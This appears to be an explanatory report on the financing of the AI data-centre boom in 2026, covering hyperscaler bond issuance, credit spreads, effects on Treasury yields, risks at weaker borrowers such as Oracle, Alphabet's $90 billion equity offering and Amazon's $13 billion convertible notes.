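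It's less clear what the $500 billion includes. The five hyperscalers had sold about $229 billion of bonds by early October, and Nvidia and SpaceX bring that to $279 billion. The other $220 billion or so must come from elsewhere, such as data-centre developers, other technology companies and perhaps bank loans. AFP named Microsoft among the borrowers more than three weeks before Microsoft sold bonds, which suggests that the total isn't limited to bonds or that the list was imprecise.

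Broader definitions can produce totals this large. The Federal Reserve's count includes bonds sold under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell to large institutions without registering the bonds with the regulator. Data-centre developers often borrow this way. The count excludes private placements, which a company negotiates directly with a few lenders, so even the $680 billion total omits some borrowing.

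All of these figures measure new borrowing, not the companies' total debt. If Microsoft uses $4 billion of its October proceeds to repay the notes due in February, it will have sold $25 billion of bonds but added only $21 billion to its debt. The $350 billion sometimes quoted for the hyperscalers is outstanding debt, so it can't be compared with the totals above. It also looks low for all five companies, since Alphabet, Oracle and Meta alone owed about $335 billion by early autumn.

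Comparisons with 2024 exaggerate the growth because hyperscalers borrowed unusually little that year. Vanguard puts the five companies' bond sales at $50 billion in 2020 and $20 billion in 2024. Their US sales to the end of October were 3.6 times the 2020 figure and about nine times the 2024 figure.

AI's share of the bond market also depends on which companies are counted. Vanguard puts the five hyperscalers at 11% of US investment-grade bond sales from January to July, up from 6% in 2025. Chris Della Fave of the fundraising adviser Post Oak Group told AFP that AI makes up 25% of all corporate bond sales. His estimate covers many more companies, so both figures can be right.

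金融界 ranks Amazon as the world's fourth-largest bond issuer in 2026, behind only Germany, the European Union and Italy. The United States borrows trillions of dollars a year but isn't ahead of Amazon, so the ranking must leave out most of the bonds that governments sell at regular auctions. The ranking among companies, with Amazon first and Alphabet second, is more meaningful.

### Forecasts for 2027

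Goldman Sachs expects borrowing to rise to $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to The Straits Times. The article presents this as a continuation of the $500 billion figure, so it seems to cover the whole technology sector. It almost certainly covers more than the five hyperscalers, because otherwise they would be borrowing more than they are expected to spend on capital projects, while also earning hundreds of billions of dollars from their businesses. Analysts' average forecast for that spending in 2027 is $1.08 trillion, according to Vanguard's data from the end of July.

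The five had sold $303 billion of bonds by early December, about 39% of the $777 billion that analysts expected them to spend on capital projects in 2026. If that ratio holds, they will sell roughly $420 billion in 2027. If instead the cash available from their businesses doesn't grow and they borrow all of the extra $303 billion they are expected to spend that year, they will sell roughly $600 billion. Share sales would lower both estimates. Even the higher estimate is only half of Goldman's $1.2 trillion forecast, which therefore depends heavily on smaller and riskier companies being able to borrow too.

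Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, forecasts that a group of hyperscalers and neoclouds (newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips) will invest nearly $4.5 trillion over the next three years. This total is investment, not debt, and the companies will pay for much of it from their own earnings.

Analysts expected the five hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027, at $1.19 trillion in 2028 and $1.15 trillion in 2029. If it does, and their revenue keeps growing, the companies should need to borrow less each year. But Amazon and Alphabet both raised their 2026 budgets during the year, and Microsoft has said its spending will grow faster in 2027, so a plateau in 2028 is far from certain.

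## Whether AI borrowing is straining investors and raising interest rates

The alarm over AI borrowing in October 2026 combined three claims: investors are nearing the limit of how many of these bonds they can hold, the borrowing is raising the interest rates the US government pays, and a slowdown in AI would spread losses through credit markets. Any one of these could be true without the others, and some are better supported than others.

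### A split bond market

By September, AI companies were paying more to borrow than other companies with high credit ratings. KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters story, puts the average spread at about 115 basis points for AI-related borrowers and 78 for the whole investment-grade market. Russell Brownback, a senior bond investor at the asset manager BlackRock, said some AA companies were borrowing at spreads close to those of BBB companies, which rank six steps lower.

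Buyers were eager for bonds from other industries. The insurance broker Aon sold $13.5 billion of bonds that month to pay for an acquisition and drew $65 billion of orders, 4.8 times the amount on offer. The spread on its 30-year bonds fell by 35 basis points during the sale, compared with 25 on Alphabet's longest bonds in August. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said investors still had cash but many preferred to invest it outside AI.

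Bonds from large technology companies have only recently begun to trade at wider spreads, on average, than the rest of the investment-grade index. In October, 鉅亨網's *高盛示警* (2026) reported on a note by Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman Sachs, about nine technology companies, including Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle. Removing them from the index would have lowered its average spread by 2 to 2.5 basis points, whereas a year earlier it would have raised the average by 0.5 basis points.

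Those changes are small because the nine companies make up only a little over 6% of the index, up from just under 4%. To move the average that much, their bonds must pay roughly 35 to 40 basis points more than the rest of the index, which fits the gap that Reuters reports. By the same calculation, they paid about 12 basis points less than the rest a year earlier, when lenders accepted lower rates from these companies because they considered them safe.

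### Which investors are short of room

The nine companies' 6% share of the index doesn't suggest that investors across the market have reached their limits on holding this debt. A fund that copies the index would have, on average, less than 1% of its money in each company, well below the usual limits of 2–3% on a single borrower.

Life insurers and pension funds reach those limits much sooner because they buy mostly long bonds, and the nine companies have sold a lot of them. Weighted by how much each bond's price responds to interest rates, the companies' bonds make up nearly 8% of the index.

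Moran also said some institutions were close to their limits once they counted debt from related data-centre projects. For example, a $20 billion portfolio that can put 2%, or $400 million, into any one company might hold $300 million of Meta's own bonds and $150 million of debt from a separate company that owns a data centre and relies on Meta's backing. The portfolio has room for another $100 million if the manager counts only Meta's own bonds, but is already $50 million over the limit if the manager counts both.

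Most other funds are able to buy more of the debt but are reluctant to. Nick Elfner, who helps run research at Breckinridge Capital Advisors, said investors can plan for heavy borrowing if companies tell them in advance, but a surprise bond sale a few months after the last one damages confidence.

AI borrowing has surprised even the banks that arrange the bond sales. Goldman's September forecasts implied that hyperscalers would sell about $262 billion of bonds in 2026, but the companies passed that figure in early November. Goldman had also expected Microsoft not to need debt before the end of the year and was proved wrong in less than a day, according to ifeng's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), which reports on a November note by the bank's credit strategist Amanda Lynam.

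Lynam attributes the extra borrowing to the five hyperscalers' combined negative free cash flow in the third quarter and to some of them raising money early for 2027. Early borrowing should reduce what they need next year, so it takes up less of investors' capacity over time than November's surge suggests. But it can also prompt more early borrowing. Meta said in a regulatory filing that it needed to secure capital before competitors exhausted the available sources. If several companies reason that way, they all borrow at once and increase the competition for capital that they were trying to avoid.

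### What room costs

The hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week around the start of November. Lynam found that new-issue concessions on AI-related bonds averaged about 18 basis points in the first days of that month, compared with less than 7 on other companies' bonds and about 8 on AI bonds since the start of 2025.

ifeng describes these concessions as close to what junk-rated companies pay. That is misleading, because a concession is only the extra yield over a company's own older bonds. The average spread on junk bonds was about 324 basis points at the time, nearly three times the September average for AI companies.

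Alphabet and Amazon can easily afford concessions of that size. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, doubts that companies expecting AI to return 30% or more a year care much about paying another 50 or 100 basis points, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*.

Wider spreads normally balance supply and demand by attracting lenders and discouraging borrowers. If he is right that the companies hardly respond, spreads have to widen until they attract enough lenders to buy all the bonds the companies want to sell.

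The companies have found buyers for their bonds so far. Microsoft drew $115 billion of orders and Meta €53 billion within a week of each other, although order books exaggerate demand. Meta borrowed about $5 billion more than it had planned.

New money in bond funds would not have been enough to buy the hyperscalers' bonds. Papai counted $12 billion of net inflows to investment-grade funds in the six weeks after late August, which was healthy by recent standards but less than a fifth of what the hyperscalers sold in that week. Insurers and pension funds have their own money to invest, and bondholders have interest and repayments to reinvest, but the rest of the buyers had to sell other assets.

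There are signs that this selling affected other companies. The average investment-grade spread was about 89 basis points on 4 November, up from 78 in September, according to Lynam. If AI bonds are 6% of the index, their spreads would have had to widen by roughly 180 basis points to cause that increase alone, and there is no sign in the November sales that they widened that much. The two figures may come from different indices, though, and investors had other worries that week, including US elections.

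### Cheap, or priced for risk

Some investors think the AI bonds are a bargain. Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, sees a possible "generational opportunity" in their yields. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) calculates that hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. The added debt is about 1.1 times the added earnings, which is low for any large company.

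However, those earnings are measured before capital spending, which the borrowing is meant to fund. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about negative $200 billion in 2027 and not turn positive until 2029.

Invesco discloses that it may hold these companies' debt, so it could gain if other investors agree with Brill. Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank also thinks concerns about credit quality may be overblown, and another part of JPMorgan helped sell Amazon's July bonds. Cautious investors who are waiting to buy would benefit from lower bond prices. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management said many investors were keeping money aside to buy hyperscaler debt if spreads widened further.

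Brill uses the word "generational", but he is also holding cash back because he expects the bonds to get cheaper. Queen similarly thinks the bonds may be a better deal later, even if they look like a good one now. The optimists and the sceptics therefore mostly agree about what to do this year.

Investors have reason to be patient. From January to early November, US investment-grade bonds returned only 0.1% more than Treasuries, according to Lynam, because falling prices offset nearly all the extra interest. Goldman now prefers BBB bonds to those rated A and AA, it seems partly because so much AI debt comes from highly rated companies.

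Whether the bonds are cheap depends on why the spreads are wide. If spreads are wide just because so many bonds are being sold, a patient holder gets paid extra for little added risk. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks they are wide because investors have become less confident in the hyperscalers' finances. He points out that banks sell more bonds than any other industry, yet the cost of insuring their debt held steady in September while the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt rose.

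That evidence is weaker than it looks. Investors have had decades to make room for bank bonds in their portfolios, while hyperscaler borrowing surprised them. Funds that own too many hyperscaler bonds can also buy insurance on them as a hedge, which raises the price of that insurance even if nobody expects a default.

The size of the gap also suggests that the volume of bond sales is causing it. If bondholders lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default, an extra 37 basis points makes up for an added default risk of about 0.6% a year, or one in 160. The portfolio managers Reuters interviewed said they weren't at all worried about hyperscalers defaulting. Papai also found that spreads on a basket of AI bonds tended to widen as each wave of sales began and narrow in quiet months.

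Microsoft has the top credit rating and still expects positive free cash flow, so the premium it paid over its older bonds in October is hard to blame on its finances. Oracle's notes due in 2031 carried a spread about six times Microsoft's, far more than the volume of new bonds could explain. For Alphabet and Amazon, that volume is probably the main reason for higher borrowing costs.

### How AI debt could raise government yields

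The yield on ten-year Treasuries passed 5.3% in early October, its highest since 2002 and up from about 4.2% at the end of 2025. Treasury yields matter more to Alphabet and Amazon than their spreads do. Papai calculates that spreads made up less than 13% of the average investment-grade yield in September, a record low, and the Treasury yield made up the rest.

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, told The Straits Times that AI debt was helping to push up Treasury yields because investors who might have bought Treasuries could buy Microsoft bonds instead. Economists call this crowding out. For example, if the Treasury needs to sell $40 billion of ten-year notes and investors who would have bought $2 billion of them choose Microsoft's bonds, it has to sell the full $40 billion at a yield that attracts other buyers. Treasury yields in turn affect the rates on mortgages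 and company loans.

The Treasury and the AI companies borrow almost regardless of the interest rate. If their borrowing is raising rates and crowding out others, the people who borrow less are therefore mostly those who do respond to rates, such as home buyers and smaller business owners.

Malek's example leaves out what Microsoft does with the money. If Microsoft keeps the cash in Treasuries until it needs to spend it, it replaces the lender the government lost. Alphabet, which had $242 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, probably holds a lot of government debt. The pressure on interest rates comes later, when companies spend the money and compete for builders, electrical equipment and power. That raises prices and incomes, and the central bank may raise interest rates in response.

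By that reasoning, the construction matters more than the bonds that finance it. A data centre that Amazon pays for with its own cash also adds to demand, and Amazon may have to sell Treasuries to raise that cash.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that AI companies' need for capital may be helping to raise real (after-inflation) interest rates around the world, but it gives no figure for the effect.

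### How large the effect could be

The US federal deficit was about $1.8 trillion in the fiscal year to September 2025, and the Treasury has to borrow roughly that much each year on top of replacing old debt. At the same pace, it would borrow about $1.35 trillion in nine months. Here are three counts of AI-related borrowing from January to about the end of September 2026 against that figure:

| | $ billion | Share of net Treasury borrowing |
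|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers, bonds in the US market | 157 | 12% |
| Five hyperscalers, bonds in all currencies | 229 | 17% |
| Whole technology sector | about 500 | 37% |

Even 12% is a lot for five companies. But these shares don't measure how much interest rates rose, because that depends on how readily investors swap one kind of bond for another. The comparison may overstate AI borrowing because it counts all new AI debt, including any that replaces old debt, but only net Treasury borrowing. It also understates the interest-rate risk that AI borrowing adds for investors, because the hyperscalers' bonds run much longer than the average Treasury and so carry more of that risk per dollar.

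The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the federal budget for US lawmakers, estimates that interest rates rise by about two basis points when federal debt rises by one percentage point of GDP. As a rough guide, this suggests that $500 billion of debt, which is about 1.6% of the United States' roughly $32 trillion GDP, would add about 3 basis points.

Bond investors may already have taken next year's borrowing into account. Adding all of the $1.2 trillion that Goldman expects in 2027 brings the effect to about 11 basis points, while the ten-year yield had risen by about 110. The rule describes government debt over long periods, so a sudden investment boom could have a larger effect, but that effect would have to be five times as large to explain half of the rise.

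The timing also fits poorly with the crowding-out argument. Papai noted that AI companies had sold no bonds of more than $3 billion in September or the first half of October, though his count apparently excludes Amazon's sterling sale. The ten-year yield reached its high during that lull, the longest since the AI building boom began. Expected borrowing could still have contributed, but investors weren't choosing between Treasuries and new large AI bonds that week.

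Spreads on other companies' bonds were still close to historic lows in September, after eight months of heavy AI borrowing. If that borrowing were draining money from the market, those spreads should have widened early, because investors raising money to buy Amazon's bonds would more naturally sell other corporate bonds than Treasuries. AI debt could still have been crowding out other borrowers, since spreads would also stay the same if it raised Treasury and corporate yields equally.

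Causes of higher interest rates other than AI borrowing are easier to identify. The war with Iran and high energy prices had raised inflation, and the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates again. Hedge funds held a record 7% of all Treasuries at the end of 2025 and have since reduced that share. Yields also reached their highest levels in nearly two decades in several other advanced economies whose governments have budget problems. 鉅亨網 reports that about a quarter of French corporate bonds yielded less than French government debt in October, which has more to do with conditions in France than with borrowing for data centres.

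In Britain, the Bank of England attributes the rise in yields mainly to energy prices and resilient growth, which have led investors to expect higher central bank rates. It gives less weight to the term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding long bonds, which a glut of those bonds would normally raise. The British evidence therefore suggests that bond supply is not the main cause, though the United States could be different.

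The same report says AI investment has supported global growth, and stronger growth leads investors to expect higher rates. AI may therefore be raising government yields more by supporting growth than by competing for investors' money.

Chris Della Fave of Post Oak Group told The Straits Times that, because of AI debt, he wouldn't expect yields to fall dramatically even if the war and the oil market settled down. His explanation will be much more plausible if energy prices and inflation fall and the ten-year yield stays near 5.3%.

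### Oracle and the weaker borrowers

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in late September that markets could still fall more sharply, especially if worries about AI development or adoption lowered expected earnings. The committee put AI-related debt issued worldwide in 2026 at about $450 billion by early September, more than double the total for 2025, according to *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026). The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the BBC on 1 October that investors were pricing every AI company as a winner. His counterexample was Netscape, a web browser company that lost to its competitors, though he described it as the first leader in internet search.

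Alphabet and Amazon can lose money on AI and still repay their bonds from advertising, retail and ordinary cloud computing, but many other borrowers can't. Some specialist cloud companies do little besides rent out AI chips, and have paid more than 9% to borrow. If rents fall, they have no other business to cover the interest, and the chips that back their loans lose value at the same time. Queen avoids companies with a single source of revenue for this reason. By November, spreads had widened for lower-rated AI borrowers, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

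Oracle is in between, with an established software business but $125 billion of debt, shrinking cash reserves and a possible delay to a huge data-centre project in New Mexico. The yearly cost of insuring its debt for five years reached a record 261 basis points in October. If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, that price implies about a one-in-five chance of default within five years. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers want a profit for taking the risk and funds also buy this insurance to hedge against AI trouble in general.

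Malek warned that if Oracle couldn't pay for something, the problem could spread to other AI financing. Oracle has since raised $20 billion and says it has all the money it needs for its OpenAI contract, so a cash shortage in the next few months is less likely. The funding would not help much if OpenAI later used less computing than it agreed to pay for.

Losses would spread from one company to another through contracts. For example, a developer might set up a separate company that borrows $10 billion to build a data centre. An AI start-up agrees to rent the building for 15 years, and a hyperscaler guarantees the rent. Lenders accept a fairly low interest rate because they are relying on the hyperscaler's guarantee. If the start-up fails, the lenders still get their money, but the hyperscaler pays rent on a building it may not need, probably at a time when its own AI sales are weak.

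Alphabet alone has $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. That is a little over half the cash its operations bring in each year, though Alphabet is very unlikely to have to pay the full amount, or to pay it all at once.

Lynam estimates that the hyperscalers have $1.7 trillion of lease commitments, over three-quarters of them on leases that haven't started, and $1.9 trillion of other purchase commitments, of which $685 billion is due by the end of 2027. Together with the companies' existing debt, these commitments roughly match the Bank of England's estimate of just over $4 trillion, which also includes guarantees. Most of this is money the companies will pay for buildings, chips and electricity they expect to use, so it isn't a forecast of losses, but the commitments make their costs harder to cut.

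### How Alphabet's and Amazon's bonds could fall without a default

If investors wanted an extra half a percentage point of spread, three of the bonds Alphabet sold in August would lose this much of their price, assuming they were trading at face value and Treasury yields didn't change:

| Bond | Coupon | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Due 2031 | 4.875% | −2.2% |
| Due 2036 | 5.450% | −3.7% |
| Due 2066 | 6.500% | −6.7% |

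The loss on the 40-year bond is slightly more than a year's interest, and it could happen without any change in Alphabet's finances. If a specialist cloud company defaulted and clients pulled money out of a fund that had lent to it, the fund's manager would need cash quickly. The manager might not find a buyer for the defaulted loan, and so would sell Alphabet's and Amazon's bonds, which trade easily. If several funds did this in the same week, the bonds' prices would fall.

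Rating changes could add to the selling. S&P lowered its outlooks on Meta and the chip company Broadcom in late October, partly because of commitments that don't appear as debt in their accounts. But Goldman thinks AI companies generally have high enough ratings to keep borrowing even after downgrades of several steps. It compares their situation to the pharmaceutical industry's slow decline in ratings a decade ago.

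Stock market losses can spread to bonds too. The Bank of England warned that a severe fall in share prices might force global investors to cut their borrowing and sell other assets, including government debt, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reports that in July the Bank had modelled a fall in AI shares that reduced UK GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points. Brill adds that banks, utilities and industrial companies have benefited from the AI boom, and nobody really knows how strong their finances would look without it.

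A slowdown could also help the holders of Alphabet's and Amazon's bonds. The bonds are cheap mainly because investors expect the companies to issue many more. If the companies cut their building plans, they would need to borrow less, and the extra spread that investors charge for future supply could shrink. Frightened investors might also buy Treasuries, which would lower Treasury yields and raise the prices of other safe bonds. The bonds could therefore do fairly well even in a terrible year for shareholders. How much this would help depends on how quickly the companies can stop spending. Given their commitments due by 2027, that would probably take a year or more.

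The Nasdaq index, which is made up largely of technology shares, fell nearly 7% in July. On 5 November, after US elections in which many winning candidates had promised limits on data centres, the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4% in a day. Later that month, companies in the broader Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week, then recovered part of it. The Bank of England found that the damage to other markets was limited.

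That is encouraging, but all three were falls in share prices, and none of them began with a large AI borrower missing a payment.

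## Alphabet's share sale and Amazon's convertible notes

Both companies also raised money by selling securities tied to their share prices. Alphabet sold $50 billion of ordinary and preferred shares in the first week of June 2026 and arranged to sell up to $40 billion more over time. In December, Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible notes, which are bonds that holders can exchange for shares, or the shares' value in cash, at a price set in advance.

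### What Alphabet sold

On 1 June, Alphabet (2026) announced a plan to raise $80 billion. It increased the total to $84.75 billion when it set the prices a day later. The underwriters then used their options to buy more, bringing the total to $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). Most of the prices below come from Alphabet's second announcement (2026). Class A shares carry votes, unlike Class C shares.

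| Part | Amount ($ billion) | Price | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 20.7 | $355.20 (Class A), $351.80 (Class C) | Public |
| Mandatory convertible preferred shares | 19.3 | $50 per depositary share | Public |
| Ordinary shares | 10.0 | $351.81 (Class A), $348.20 (Class C) | Berkshire Hathaway |
| "At-the-market" programme | up to 40.0 | Market price on the day | Public, over time |

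The two public offerings together were the largest US sale of new shares by a company already on the stock market, according to Davis Polk's *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings*. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built, paid about 1% less per share than the public, saving roughly $100 million. It had agreed to its price a day earlier, and its reputation may have helped Alphabet sell the rest.

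Alphabet sold about 87 million ordinary shares to the public and Berkshire for $30.7 billion. It has roughly 12 billion shares, so existing shareholders gave up about 0.7% of the company. At the third quarter's rate, Alphabet's operating income after 21% tax is about $128 billion a year, of which about $920 million belongs to the new shareholders. Borrowing $30.7 billion at 5.45%, the coupon on Alphabet's ten-year bonds in August, would cost about $1.3 billion a year after tax.

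So the shares looked cheaper than bonds at first. But bond interest stays the same while profits can grow, and Alphabet's operating income was growing by 30% a year. At that pace, the shares would become more expensive in less than a year and a half, and they have no maturity date. But Alphabet never has to repay the money raised from shares, which is worth a lot if its AI spending turns out badly.

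The preferred shares are a mixture of the two. A $50 depositary share represents a twentieth of a preferred share and pays a 6.25% dividend, or about $3.13 a year. In May 2029 it turns into ordinary shares whether the holder likes it or not, and the number depends on the share price at the time. Here is how the Class A version compares with putting $50 into Class A shares at the June price, leaving out dividends:

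| Class A price in May 2029 | Value of the preferred | Value of $50 in ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $35 | $35 |
| $400 | $50 | $56 |
| $500 | $56 | $70 |

Holders take the whole loss if the shares fall, but miss the first 25% of any gain. The dividends, about $9 over the three years, compensate them for that. They cost Alphabet $1.2 billion a year, although it can pay them in shares instead of cash. Alphabet will issue about 44 million shares for this money if the share price rises by 25% or more, and about 54 million if the price falls.

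### Selling shares to cover employees' taxes

Alphabet expects to use about $30 billion from the at-the-market programme to cover taxes that employees owe when their stock awards vest in 2026. It calls this an administrative change. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* therefore argues that only $50 billion of the original $80 billion plan really matters to investors.

Suppose an Alphabet employee receives 100 shares worth $350 each and owes 40% in tax. Under the old arrangement, Alphabet keeps 40 of the shares, gives the employee 60 and pays the $14,000 of tax in cash. Under the new one, it does the same, then sells 40 new shares to recover the $14,000. The employee's outcome doesn't change, but Alphabet has $14,000 more in cash and its profits are split across 40 more shares.

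At June's prices, $30 billion comes to about 85 million shares, nearly as many as Alphabet sold to Berkshire and the public combined. The proceeds go to the tax authorities in place of cash that Alphabet can now spend on data centres.

### Why bond investors expected more borrowing anyway

许 reports that bondholders took Alphabet's share sale as a sign that the company would spend more without borrowing less. The sale should have been good news for them, because $50 billion of new shares adds $50 billion of equity that can absorb losses before bondholders do.

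Alphabet gave them good reason in its announcement. The company repeated that capital spending would rise significantly in 2027, and listed debt and cash from operations among its other sources of funding. It described the share sale as a way to fund its investments "in a balanced way", which suggests that equity and debt would grow together. For example, a company that keeps debt at a fifth of its total funding can borrow another $12.5 billion after selling $50 billion of shares.

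The sale was also small compared with Alphabet's capital spending, which in the third quarter alone was slightly more than the company had raised in June.

As the bond investors had expected, Alphabet did not pause its borrowing after the share sale. In July, it added $15 billion to its spending plan for the year. Between August and November, it sold about $43 billion of bonds, including the $25 billion sale of dollar bonds. It might have borrowed even more without the new shares.

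### How Amazon's notes work

Amazon announced its convertible note sale on the morning of 1 December and priced it that evening. Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026) lists the terms. The notes pay 0.75% annual interest and mature on 15 January 2030. Only large institutions could buy them. The banks have 13 days from the 4 December closing date to buy up to $2 billion more.

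Each $1,000 note converts into 2.9306 shares, equivalent to $341.23 a share. Amazon's shares closed that day at $262.48, so they would have to rise 30%, or nearly 9% a year, before converting was worthwhile. If holders convert, Amazon repays the $1,000 in cash and can pay anything above that in cash, shares or both, according to Second Order by TKN (2026), in *Amazon closes a $13 billion convertible, due 2030*.

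Alphabet keeps the money it raised from its preferred shares whatever happens to its share price, while Amazon must repay $13 billion in cash on its convertible notes in 2030. The notes also rank equally with Amazon's ordinary bonds, so they don't protect other lenders the way a share sale does.

### What the 0.75% leaves out

Interest on the convertible notes is $97.5 million a year. Amazon's three-year notes from July pay 4.6%, according to Davis Polk's *Amazon.com $25 billion notes offering*, but yields rose in the autumn. Alphabet's bonds due in 2031 were yielding about 5.3% in early November. An ordinary Amazon bond due in early 2030 would probably have yielded about 5.2% by December, though this is an estimate.

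At 5.2%, interest on $13 billion would be $676 million a year. The convertible saves Amazon $579 million of that each year, or $1.8 billion by maturity. Investors accept the lower rate because they also get the right to profit if Amazon's shares rise. In present value, they are paying about $1.64 billion for that right.

Amazon then spent most of this, $1.385 billion, on capped calls from banks. These options pay Amazon when its share price is above the conversion price. The payment is designed to match what Amazon owes noteholders who convert, but it stops growing once the shares reach $524.96, twice their price on 1 December. Alphabet bought similar protection for its preferred shares, with a cap 50% above the June price.

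After the banks' discount and the capped calls, Amazon has $11.575 billion left. It will pay $97.5 million a year and then $13 billion at maturity, a borrowing cost of about 4.6% a year. That is roughly 0.6 percentage points less than the estimate for an ordinary bond, and saves Amazon about $70 million a year. The convertible would not have saved any money if Amazon could still have borrowed at July's rate of 4.6%.

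Taxes could also wipe out the saving. The comparison assumes Amazon can deduct the cost of the capped calls as if it were interest, which US tax rules allow when a company formally links the options to the notes. Without that deduction, the notes would cost about 4.4% after tax and the ordinary bond about 4.1%.

Amazon's accounts will understate the cost of the notes. Under US accounting rules, companies normally deduct the cost of a capped call from shareholders' equity and never record it as an expense, so Amazon's reported interest on the notes will be close to 0.75%.

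### What happens in January 2030

The outcome depends on Amazon's share price at maturity. The last three columns are in billions of dollars and cover the whole $13 billion issue.

| Share price | Value of a $1,000 note | Owed to holders above $13 billion | Received from the capped calls | Net extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $350 | $1,026 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| $500 | $1,465 | 6.05 | 6.05 | 0 |
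| $700 | $2,051 | 13.67 | 7.00 | 6.67 |

If the shares are at $250 when the notes mature, holders won't convert. They will get their $1,000 back after three years of very little interest, and the capped calls will expire worthless. Holders of an earlier Amazon convertible had a similar outcome, though they had earned a decent rate of interest. Amazon redeemed the last €240 million of those 6.875% notes at face value when its shares were trading well below the conversion price of €84.88 (Amazon, 2009).

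At a share price of $350, noteholders make a small profit from converting, and the banks cover it. Amazon's borrowing cost is still about 4.6%, as it is at any price up to the cap.

At a share price of $700, Amazon would have to pay $6.67 billion that the capped calls don't cover, which would raise its borrowing cost to about 19% a year. It could pay this with about 9.5 million new shares, less than 0.1% of the company. Shareholders would be unlikely to complain, since their shares would have risen by 167%. The ordinary bond would have been cheaper at any share price above roughly $530, so Amazon gets its saving in exchange for giving up some of the gains above that price.

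Second Order by TKN calculates that the notes would convert into about 38.1 million shares. Amazon would issue far fewer because it repays the $13 billion in cash, and the capped calls reduce the number further.

### Why Amazon chose a convertible

Amazon hasn't said why it sold convertible notes instead of ordinary ones. In its announcements, it gave much the same general corporate purposes as in July for the money left after buying the capped calls. It also said the capped calls should limit dilution, but that explains only why it bought them.

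Cost alone is a weak explanation, because the estimated saving of $70 million a year, even if correct, is about 0.03% of Amazon's $220 billion spending plan for 2026. In July, Amazon was willing to pay a similar amount in extra interest rather than wait for a better market.

Ordinary bonds had become more expensive, which helps explain the timing. Gianpaolo Arpaia, who runs convertible sales at Citizens Capital Markets & Advisory, expects companies to keep using convertibles as long as interest rates stay high, according to 金融界's *AI投资热潮掀起史无前例融资潮！亚马逊(AMZN.US)130亿美元可转债发行创纪录 科技巨头加速筹集资金* (2026). But nothing suggests that Amazon couldn't sell ordinary bonds. Microsoft and Meta had both sold large amounts of them a month earlier, and S&P's outlook for Meta is weaker than its outlook for Amazon.

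The search for new buyers has the strongest evidence. 金融界 reports that orders exceeded the size of the sale and came from both new and existing investors. Many buyers of convertibles are specialist funds with little interest in an ordinary Amazon bond, including hedge funds that buy the notes while betting against the shares. Jason Wood, who runs the convertible adviser J. Wood Capital Advisors, said he expects the big technology companies to use every market open to them because they need so much money.

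Amazon also had a reason to avoid its usual lenders. In July it had told its underwriters that it didn't plan to borrow again in 2026. Selling convertible notes still departs from that plan, but it relies less on the bond funds that had heard about the plan.

The convertible market may not have room for many more sales like Amazon's, though. Arpaia called the deal modest by the standards of investment-grade bonds but very large for convertibles, and Wood worries that technology companies are raising borrowing costs in the convertible market too. It was the largest convertible sale ever, excluding those that force holders to convert. The money left after paying for the capped calls would cover about 19 days of Amazon's capital spending at its 2026 rate.
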